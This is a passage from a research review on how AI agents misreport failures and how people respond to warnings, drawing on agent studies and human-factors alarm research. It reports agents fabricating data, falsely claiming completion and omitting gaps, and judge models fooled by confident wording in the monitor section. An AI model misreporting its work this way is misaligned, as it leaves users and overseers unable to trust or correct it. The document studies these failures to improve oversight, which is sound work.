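With this instruction, the dishonesty rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The answers to 92 questions improved and one got worse. Instructions that told the model to check the result without giving it a named way to report failure left the rate at 4.5% or 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models fabricate largely because their prompts require an answer and offer no alternative.

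Adding the status line to prompts from existing frameworks had a smaller effect. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents. Ordinary software can also read the line and alert someone without interpreting the rest of the answer. When the model wrote FAILED, the text below it was honest more than 99% of the time.

The four-field format that Zhu and colleagues tested works in a similar way. A plain instruction to be open about failures reduced false success from 22.8% to 9.3%, while the four-field format reduced it to 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%, so the models did not become more truthful just by refusing to help. The format changed several things at once, and the experiment cannot show which made the difference.

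Kaynar and colleagues had less success with a plain instruction to report missing data and never invent values. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but not for partial results, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't report missing rows it hasn't noticed. The status line did work on unsignalled failures, but its instruction listed most of the kinds in the test, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. A table with half its rows missing and the rest plausible would be harder to recognize from such a list.

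The tests of the status line and the four-field format included only failed tools, so a model that always reported failure would have looked perfect. The sales manager also needs to know how often her agent reports a failure on days when all three databases work.

### A second model as monitor

A company could instead have another model check the agent's work. Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. He measured the chance that a judge would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored only 0.64. Giving the judges the full task requirements, which the agents had never seen, did not help.

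Confident language seemed to mislead the judges. Three of them gave runs with phrases such as "has been successfully cancelled" failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted a problem. The judges detected failures when agents admitted them but missed the denied ones, which are the main reason a company needs a monitor. Confident closing messages can't fully explain these errors, because removing them raised the best judge's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and judges also did poorly on AppWorld, where there was no closing message. Advani suggests that judges there treated a long series of actions as a sign of success.

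A simple program that counted words and phrases did better, with a score of about 0.83. When Advani set it to flag a tenth of all runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and its score dropped below 0.7 when he trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse.

Kaynar and colleagues also encountered false alarms. They first had a stronger model decide whether the agent had fabricated its answer. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They then moved most of the checking into ordinary code, which looks for the answer's main figures in the tool outputs and recalculates sums and averages. The model still checks for errors during the run and, at the end, checks whether the agent has answered a different question. When the monitor rejects an answer,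 the agent gets one chance to revise it.

This version cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. When results were partial, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor activated only after an error, which partial data never produced, and a total calculated from half the rows passes a check against those rows. An effective check would need outside information, such as how many rows the table should have.

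Shin had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the scan descriptions for anything important that GPT-4o mini had left out. Claude identified the urgent finding in all 24 cases that had one. In 24 other cases with nothing urgent, it raised three false alerts (12%), but none reported a nonexistent emergency.

Yang and colleagues report the most encouraging result for a model as judge. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a work report, the record of the work and a guide to common false claims, and had it check the report claim by claim. It scored 93% on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken detections, about 13 points more than when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. Astra is much newer than Advani's judges, but it also answered a different question. It judged whether the record supported what the agent had written, while Advani's judges decided whether the agent had completed the task.

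### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Study | Counted as untruthful | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | A value the tool did not supply, or a false reason for withholding it | Questions with a failed tool call | 14.1% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | A wrong or unsupported value | Runs with a planned fault | 17.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | A claim of success the model had not observed | Tasks with a visible failure, most with pressure | 22.8% |
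| Advani, tau2-bench | A claim of completion that the database contradicts | Failed runs | 36% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | All sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Advani, AppWorld | A recorded status of "success" | Failed runs with a usable status | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | A claim of full coverage, or silence about a gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |

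The rate of false reports depends on whether it is calculated over failed runs or all runs. The 616 false successes that Advani found in customer service are 36% of failed runs but 6% of all runs. Smyth and colleagues found misleading reviews in 55% of all their runs. Neither study's figures predict how often an ordinary user would receive a false report, because that also depends on how often the user's agent fails.

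The studies also treat omissions differently. Smyth and colleagues count an agent as misleading if it leaves a skipped file out of its report, while Zhu and colleagues count false success only when a model makes an unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues count a claim that goes beyond the evidence even if it later turns out to be true. They also have more claims to check in a long report than in a one-line answer.

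### Whether misses outnumber false alarms

Agents often leave failures out of their reports. This is well supported, because researchers have found it with broken and working tools, in simulations and real conversations, and in old and new models. It is less certain that misses outnumber false alarms, since most of the studies could not have found a false alarm. Advani looked for false reports only among failed runs, and Smyth and colleagues did not check whether agents that had touched every file wrongly reported a gap.

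The most direct comparison comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build or improve other agents and write a final report. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, vouched for a final program that differed from every version it had run. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them, but a sample that small could contain no false admissions even if the true rate were 13%. One of the nine contradicted reports, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also understated a result, saying that two test tasks had scored zero in every round when one had scored 36 and 22.

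Evidence from users supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among the Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues classified, false reports of actions outnumbered misstatements about tools by more than three to one, and only some of those misstatements were false alarms. People tend to notice and challenge a claim of success when the program still fails, but they have less reason to investigate a reported failure, so a false alarm may go unnoticed. The same bias affects the 339 challenged claims that Yang and colleagues examined.

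False alarms could also become more common as developers push agents to disclose more. In a second experiment, Shin showed models chest images and asked them to describe everything, including anything unexpected. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in four of the 11 images that had none, though that sample is small. When he asked it to count ribs instead, it reported no artificial objects, even in the images that contained them.

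*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 90% to 100% for most of the agents tested, but it uses "false alarm" in a different sense, to mean a status report that an agent repeated after the task was finished, when none was due. Such a report may be unnecessary without falsely announcing a failure.

The available evidence therefore suggests that misses are the more common error, but only the 30 reports from *AgentSWE* test for both errors directly. A further study could test this more firmly by running the status line and the four-field format on a mix of working and failed tools, and counting how often an agent reports a failure after a call that worked.

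## False alarms, missed alarms and how people respond

Agents seem to leave out real failures more often than they report false ones, but the user still has to decide whether to investigate a reported failure and whether to check work reported as successful. Alarm researchers treat these as separate decisions that should depend on different facts about the warning system.

### Compliance and reliance

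A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying with it, and a driver who looks down at the radio because the warning is silent is relying on it. Meyer (2001) suggested this distinction between compliance and reliance in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which students used a warning indicator in a task resembling the control of a production process. He developed it further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

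An agent usually reports when it finishes a task, so its success report is the equivalent of an alarm staying silent. The sales manager relies on her agent when she accepts a success report without checking it. She complies when she acts on a failure report, for example by rerunning the Asia query.

### How often a report is right

Compliance should depend on the probability that something is wrong given a warning, or the positive predictive value. Reliance should depend on the probability that nothing is wrong given silence, or the negative predictive value. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that both follow from Bayes' theorem. For an agent, let *f* be the share of tasks that fail, *h* the share of failures that the agent reports, and *a* the share of successes that it wrongly reports as failures. Then:

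Chance that a failure report is right = *fh* / (*fh* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

Chance that a success report is right = (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *a*) + *f*(1 − *h*))

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent carries out 1,000 tasks and fails 10% of them. It reports 60% of its failures and wrongly reports 2% of its successes as failures. Of the 100 failures, it reports 60 and misses 40. Of the 900 successes, it reports 882 correctly and raises 18 false alarms. The user receives 78 failure reports, of which 60 (77%) are correct, and 922 success reports, of which 882 (96%) are correct.

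The next table keeps the agent's reporting habits the same and changes only how often it fails.

| Tasks that fail | Failures reported | Failures missed | False alarms | Failure reports that are right | Success reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 20 | 23% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 60 | 40 | 18 | 77% | 96% |
| 30% | 180 | 120 | 14 | 93% | 85% |

On harder tasks, failure reports become more trustworthy and success reports less so. To judge a report, a user therefore needs to know how often the agent fails at her kind of task, as well as how honestly it describes its failures, which is what most published tests measure.

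The top row shows a familiar problem with alarms for rare events. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba pointed out that because collisions are so rare, only a small share of warnings will precede one, even if the sensor seldom gives a false alarm.

Meyer and Bitan (2002) described a related effect in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings*. A skilled operator prevents many of the faults that should set off a warning, so a larger share of the remaining warnings is false. The same could happen when a developer improves an agent. If an update cut the failure rate from 10% to 1% without changing the agent's reporting habits, the share of correct failure reports would fall from 77% to 23%. Users might conclude that the agent had become worse at reporting, even though it failed far less often. An update could also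 change the reporting habits.

### When a check is worth the time

Whether the manager should check a success report also depends on what a check costs and what it could save. Let *q* be the chance that the report is right, *c* the cost of a check and *L* the loss from a missed failure. If a check always finds the failure in time to prevent the loss, it pays when:

(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and a missed failure takes 120 minutes to repair. Checking then saves time on average if *q* is below 1 − 5/120, or 95.8%. When 10% of tasks fail, 95.7% of success reports are right, so accepting a report unchecked leads to an average of 5.2 minutes of repairs, and checking it saves almost no time. When 30% fail, the average is almost 18 minutes, and the manager should check every success report. When only 1% fail, the average is about half a minute, and she should accept the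 reports unchecked.

Real checks are less thorough. If a 5-minute check finds only half of the missed failures and 10% of tasks fail, it saves 2.6 minutes on average, less than the check takes. This calculation illustrates Bainbridge's impossible task. The manager would do better to choose which reports to check. Tasks fail more often in a month when the Asia database has been unstable, so a success report from that month deserves more suspicion.

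On the same figures, checking a failure report takes 5 minutes and could prevent a loss of 120 minutes, so it is worth doing as long as at least one report in 24 is right. The reports meet that threshold even in the top row of the table, where more than three-quarters of them are false. Ignoring them would therefore be a mistake, though an understandable one for a manager to make.

People don't follow these calculations very closely. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to invalid ones until the end. Ugarov and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, told people the probability of a bad event and the error rates of several warning signals, then measured how much they would pay for each signal. What people would pay was only weakly related to what the signals were worth. An agent's user has less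 information than these participants, since nobody tells her the error rates.

### An experiment with two equally unreliable aids

If compliance and reliance were fully separate, false alarms would reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a University of Illinois technical report.

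Thirty-two students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place at the top of a screen, and they checked a gauge below it that was deliberately hard to read. Every 30 seconds, the gauge got a new target value and a new safe range, and the students had to press a key if the needle had left that range. The needle left the range in half of the trials.

One group had no help. The other three had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials:

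| Aid | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 |

The two imperfect aids were each right in 60% of trials. The false-alarm-prone aid was right 56% of the time when it raised an alarm and always right when it didn't. For the miss-prone aid, these rates were reversed. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

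To score how well the students distinguished failures from normal readings, they used *d′*, a measure from signal detection theory that is zero for someone who guesses.

| Aid | Detection score (*d′*) | Response time, all failures | Response time after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | n/a |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |
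| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |

For a person equally prone to both kinds of error, scores of 3.03, 2.61 and 2.04 correspond to about 94%, 90% and 85% correct answers. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid did significantly worse than those with the miss-prone aid and those with no aid. The difference between the latter two groups could be due to chance.

False alarms reduced compliance, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Students took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm if the aid often gave false ones, apparently because they checked the gauge first. But students with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid.

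Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well the students tracked the target early in each trial, before any failure or alarm. A student who relied on the aid could ignore the gauge during this time and concentrate on the joystick. Tracking error averaged 182 with the miss-prone aid, as one would expect from people who kept glancing at the gauge. But it averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, even though that aid never missed a failure. The difference between the two groups was not significant, but the false-alarm group tracked significantly worse than the group with the perfect aid.

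The technical report gives an average error of 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, yet it describes the perfect aid as an improvement, so the two figures are probably swapped. The conclusion holds either way, because both are well below 182.

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harm both compliance and reliance, while misses harm only reliance. They offered three explanations for why false alarms harm reliance. The false-alarm group heard far more alarms, which may have been distracting. False alarms are also easy to notice and annoying, so people may decide the aid is bad in general. Finally, people may check the gauge before an alarm sounds so that they can judge the alarm more quickly.

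That last possibility weakens the conclusion. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. If a student knew that an alarm was probably coming and would be right little more than half the time, she had a good reason to look at the gauge early, even if she fully trusted the aid when it gave no alarm. The researchers doubted this explanation because the group's decisions were slower, not faster. But people might look at the gauge early and still need more time to decide.

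Eye tracking measures attention more directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone while searching for targets and watching system gauges. Pilots spent 13.0% of their time looking at the gauges with no automated aid and 5.7% with a perfect one. With an aid whose errors were mostly misses, this rose to 18.6%. With an aid whose errors were mostly false alarms, it was 11.3%, so that aid saved them little attention even though it rarely missed a failure.

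The false alarms also delayed the pilots' first look at the gauges. When busy with a target, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm, compared with about 4 seconds for those with the perfect or the miss-prone aid. The slower group then spent several more seconds making sure the alarm was real. These numbers come from few events, since each pilot experienced only ten system failures and the false-alarm-prone aid gave three false alarms.

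### Whether compliance and reliance are independent

Each aid in Dixon's experiment made only one kind of error, which real warning systems rarely do. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler therefore tested aids that made both kinds. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits and decided whether each grid contained a 3, much as a security officer searches a suitcase scan for a weapon. In some blocks of trials, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") appeared two seconds before the image.

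For two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time, and green cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other two groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, and red cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time.

They measured how much evidence people needed before they reported a threat, using a threshold *c* from signal detection theory. They then compared the thresholds with and without cues:

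Compliance = *c* without cues − *c* after a red cue

Reliance = *c* after a green cue − *c* without cues

A value of zero means the cue made no difference to a person's readiness to report a threat. Compliance with red cues was about the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. However, people relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were right, but Wiczorek and colleagues found no reliance when 75% were right, even though green cues were equally accurate in both groups.

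This result supports the one-sided pattern that Dixon and colleagues found. The objection about looking ahead does not apply, because the students had only one task and saw a cue before every image. The result also casts doubt on the idea that false alarms do more damage because they are easier to notice. Every trial had a visible cue and every answer got feedback, so both kinds of error were equally easy to notice. The researchers suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop trusting an all-clear.

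In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) reported the same pattern for thresholds and response times but did not find it in people's own ratings of their confidence. They concluded that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust".

Others dispute that trust explains both effects. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) reports an experiment in which trust explained the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence suggested that it did not explain the effect of misses on reliance. People may start checking after a miss because they know they have to, regardless of how much they trust the machine. If so, asking users how much they trust an agent would be a poor way to find out whether they check its success reports.

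False alarms are sometimes less harmful than misses, as Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*. Student pilots did a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had an alert with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and another group of 12 had one with four false alarms for every miss. Both alerts were right about 75% of the time. The group with more false alarms detected conflicts much better, scoring 3.38 compared with 1.89, and also tracked better.

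Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement, and they were comparing two separate experiments. But the alert with more false alarms was right about 70% of the time when it sounded, compared with 56% for Dixon's. They warned that the advantage might disappear if most alerts were false, as happens when the danger is rare. How often the warnings are right therefore matters more than the balance between false alarms and misses, and it again depends on the base rate.

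### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon also asked how reliable an aid must be to help. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), they combined 35 data points from 20 studies that compared people with and without an aid. The benefit shrank as the aid became less reliable and reached zero at about 70% reliability. Below that, people on average performed worse with the aid than without it. The threshold is approximate, and Wickens and Colcombe put it at around 75%.

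It is also an average over different tasks and workloads. In the drone study, both imperfect aids were right about 60% of the time, so they should have done harm, but they did so only when workload was high. Pilots then caught 92% of failures with no aid, 58% with the miss-prone aid and 42% with the false-alarm-prone one. When workload was low, pilots caught every failure with or without an aid, and an imperfect aid cut their response time from 7 seconds to about 3.

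For agents, the larger problem is that overall reliability depends on the base rate. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of its tasks and always writes "done". Its reports are right 90% of the time, well above the threshold, but they contain no information because the user gets the same message whatever happens. The agent in the first worked example reports 60% of its failures, but its overall reliability is only slightly higher, at 94%.

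The comparison with "no aid" is also less clear here, because the participants in these studies could do the monitoring themselves. If the sales manager gave up her agent's reports, she would have to inspect the work each month or compile the figures by hand, so the reports would have to be very poor before she was better off without them.

The threshold also doesn't predict when people will stop using an aid. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it.

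### What users of agents can learn from misses

Since agents mostly err by leaving failures out, these experiments suggest that users are likely to keep responding promptly to failure reports but become less willing to accept success reports. A few misses might be enough to cause this change. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a small number of misses reduced reliance disproportionately, while compliance fell only after a larger increase in false alarms.

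But people can react to misses only if they find out about them. The students in Dixon's experiment knew from the start that their aid would miss failures, and the screen flashed red after every wrong answer. They could also check the aid against a gauge a few centimeters away. They overruled it in 95% of the trials where it missed a failure, which largely explains why the misses did so little damage. An agent that leaves out failures could harm a user far more than one that reports too many, if the user doesn't expect misses and would need an hour to find one. So we shouldn't assume that false alarms are also worse than misses when agents report failures.

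In the first worked example, the agent missed 40 failures in 1,000 tasks. Suppose the user discovers only four of them. To her, 918 of the 922 success reports (99.6%) seem right, and accepting a report unchecked seems to waste about half a minute on average. If those figures were accurate, she would be right to stop checking under the rule above. But the true average is 5.2 minutes, because it includes the 36 failures she never connects with the agent, some of which may cause trouble for someone else. If she checks less, she also discovers fewer misses, which makes the agent look even more reliable.

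Complying with a warning tends to reveal false alarms. If the manager reruns the Asia query after a failure report and finds that the data were there all along, she learns at once that the report was wrong. She is less likely to discover a miss when she relies on a success report.

Even people who learn of an aid's misses may come to rely on it more. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students track a target and search photographs for human figures, with only one of the two displays visible at a time. An aid announced either "danger", which was right 70% of the time, or "safe", which was right 84% of the time. The students got feedback after each of the 100 trials. In the first 25 trials, they accepted "safe" without looking at the photographs 44% of the time. In the last 25, they did so 65% of the time, and 20 of them did so more than 90% of the time.

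The drop in checking isn't necessarily complacency. Students lost up to 5 points for missing a figure, so with a 16% chance of a miss, looking could gain them at most 0.8 points on average. Looking also took time away from the tracking task, which was worth up to 10 points. As the students checked less, their tracking improved and their detection scores stayed about the same. The study had no group whose aid never missed, so it can't show whether the misses made students rely on the aid less than they otherwise would have. It does show that people don't necessarily check more over time when an aid misses things and checking interrupts other work.

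How easily users discover misses probably varies with the kind of work. A developer whose agent falsely claims to have repaired a program will often see the program fail again within minutes, but the manager may never learn that the Asia figure was invented. If reliance depends on discovered misses, developers are likely to become warier of success reports than people who use agents for research or summaries, even if the reports are false equally often in both settings.

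The experiments also bear on attempts to make agents disclose more. Suppose an instruction raises the share of failures reported from 60% to 90%, but also raises the share of successes wrongly reported as failures from 2% to 10%. If 100 of every 1,000 tasks fail, the user now receives 90 correct failure reports and 90 false ones, and 10 failures go unreported. If she spends 5 minutes on each failure report, checks no success reports, and loses 120 minutes to each unreported failure, her total falls from 5,190 minutes to 2,100, so by this calculation the instruction is clearly worthwhile.

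But it assumes that she investigates every failure report, even though half of them are false. Dixon's students hesitated over alarms that were right slightly more than half the time. If she ignored half of the failure reports at random, she would miss another 45 failures, and the total would rise to 7,050 minutes, more than before the instruction.

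## Alarm fatigue and its causes

Better reporting can backfire if users start to ignore the reports. After many patient-monitor alarms that needed no action, hospital staff respond to warnings less often or more slowly, a problem they call alarm fatigue. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint et al., 2025) describes it as a desensitization of staff with many causes. But desensitization is only one possible explanation, and a remedy for it may do nothing about the others.

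### Overload, desensitization and crying wolf

Overload occurs when people receive more warnings than they can process alongside their other work. A nurse who is preparing medication when four monitors sound can't assess them all, so she may miss an important alarm along with the trivial ones, though she would probably miss fewer on a quieter shift.

Desensitization comes from repetition. Someone who has seen the same warning hundreds of times may stop noticing it, even if it is as accurate as ever.

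People may also respond less because they have learned that most warnings don't matter. This is the cry-wolf effect, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about in 1984. It also slowed the students in Dixon's experiment. In the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people in a laboratory task answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching.

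Matching is reasonable only up to a point. In the earlier example, where half of the failure reports were false, a manager who investigated only half of them would lose far more time than one who investigated them all.

The three explanations predict different results when someone changes the warnings:

| Change | Overload | Desensitization | Cry-wolf effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove half of the warnings at random | Responses improve | Responses decline more slowly | No change |
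| Reword the warnings or change their appearance | No change | Responses improve | No change |
| Remove only the useless warnings | Responses improve | Responses decline more slowly | Responses improve |

Hospitals usually try the last of these. It should help whatever the cause, so its success says little about which explanation is right.

### Alarms in intensive care

Klopfenstein and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care were actionable, meaning that staff needed to intervene within a certain time to prevent or reverse a patient's decline. The other alarms were not all false, because a patient's oxygen level can fall below the limit and recover before anyone reaches the bed.

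Klopfenstein and colleagues counted almost 13.5 million alarms in less than two years in the intensive care units of a Berlin university hospital, although only one unit had complete logs for the whole period.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, measured how nurses responded in a Dutch neonatal unit where each infant had a private room. Cameras fixed to ten infants' monitors photographed the door every five seconds for a total of 2,369 hours. In that time the monitors raised 5,967 critical alarms, about 2.5 an hour for each infant, and also sent them to the nurses' handheld devices.

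A nurse was already in the room for a median of 34% of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one came in within 90 seconds after only 26% of alarms. This low rate does not by itself show severe fatigue, because most of the low-oxygen and slow-heartbeat alarms ended before a nurse could have walked to the room. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, and half of the slow-heartbeat alarms 6 seconds or less.

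The nurses also seemed to choose which alarms to answer. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds that an alarm lasted and were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen. Nurses responded more to unstable infants and less to those with chronic illnesses. In a questionnaire, 56 nurses from the unit mostly considered critical alarms relevant, and they did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle.

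This pattern fits experienced judgment better than overload or desensitization. But Joshi and colleagues did not record whether any of the unanswered alarms had needed a nurse, and they did not follow the same nurses long enough to see a decline. They also chose infants who were likely to produce many alarms.

### A test in prescribing records

Doctors who order drugs by computer get warnings as text on a screen, so they are more like the readers of an agent's report. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used records of such warnings to test two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitization. The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000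 alerts about allergies and drug interactions. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

If overload was the cause, acceptance should have fallen as clinicians had more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. Ancker and colleagues found no difference in acceptance with the amount of work, whether they measured it in patients or in visits. But acceptance fell by 30% (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%) with each additional reminder per visit. It also fell by 10% for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the same reminder for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

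To test desensitization, the researchers looked at six reminders that were new during the study. If people become less responsive to a repeated warning, acceptance should start high and then decline. This happened with only one reminder, which was for flu shots, and patients seen late in the season had probably already had theirs.

Ancker and colleagues concluded that their results supported overload but not desensitization. Their evidence for overload is weaker than it looks, because they counted repeated reminders as a sign of overload, and repeats also fit the other explanations. A clinician who has considered and rejected a reminder has little reason to accept it for the same patient a month later. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats. Even when they had accepted it the first time, they overrode 52% of the repeats, perhaps because they had already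 taken the recommended action.

Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is also evidence against overload, although it may reflect some difference in their patients. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suggest that physicians' greater training in pharmacology may explain this. If so, many physicians were rejecting alerts because they thought they knew better, not because they were tired of them.

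Desensitization also remains possible. Six reminders are few, and these clinicians already received thousands a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. A randomized study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, did find that doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

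### When ignoring a warning is correct

The main objection to much of this research is that clinicians are often right to override an alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which the average override rate ranged from 46% to 96%. In the studies where reviewers assessed the overrides, they judged 29% to 100% appropriate.

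Whether clinicians are right to override an alert depends heavily on its type. In one study from the review, Nanji and colleagues found that outpatient clinicians overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override rates would not know that the allergy alerts were mostly a nuisance, while overriding the kidney alerts could be dangerous.

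A falling override rate can also be misleading. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts and saw its pharmacists' override rate fall from 93% to 86%. If the pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without responding differently to any of them.

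To show alarm fatigue, researchers need to know how often people act on the warnings that matter, and whether that share falls as people see more alerts. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) measured the share in an emergency department in Seoul, in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*. They reviewed the medical records behind 382 drug alerts and found that physicians had overridden 355 (93%). Most of the overrides were justified, because only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant. But the physicians had also overridden 15 of those 28.

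The physicians overrode 54% of the relevant alerts and 96% of the irrelevant ones, so they were not simply ignoring every alert. Still, overriding more than half of the relevant alerts is a serious problem, and it is not visible in the overall override rate of 93%. The exact numbers are uncertain because Park and colleagues deliberately picked alerts that physicians often overrode, and their reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant and less on which responses were appropriate.

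They also had no measurement from before the physicians grew used to the alerts. The alerts were lines of text that did not interrupt the order, so some physicians may never have noticed them. Researchers could get a firmer result by planting warnings they know to be important, early for some people and late for others, and comparing the responses.

### How users answer permission prompts

Permission prompts are the closest experiment of this kind with agents. Many agents ask the user for approval before they run a command or change a file. A coding session can bring hundreds of these prompts, nearly all for harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approved 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

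These figures have the same weakness as override rates, because approving a safe command is correct. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work, so they do not approve everything.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

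Alarm fatigue would produce this decline, but the decline is a small part of the problem, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Testers may have become desensitized, or they may have concluded from 50 harmless prompts that the next would be harmless too. Unless Anthropic chose the timing at random, the late group may also have contained more people who clicked quickly. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the result to support switching its product to an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

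Users describe their own behavior as more selective. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Thirty-four percent said they had become less careful over time, and 21% approved requests by default. But 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. Like the Dutch nurses, they seem to save their attention for warnings that look serious.

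People may overestimate how carefully they read requests. Of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they did, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make the prompts go away.

Some prompts are also hard to judge even when users pay close attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. In 80 reports, agents acted without a prompt, sometimes because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

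### Fewer prompts or better ones

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence that getting fewer prompts does not improve people's judgment, which it should if overload is the main problem. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. For a third group, a model reviewed each action automatically.

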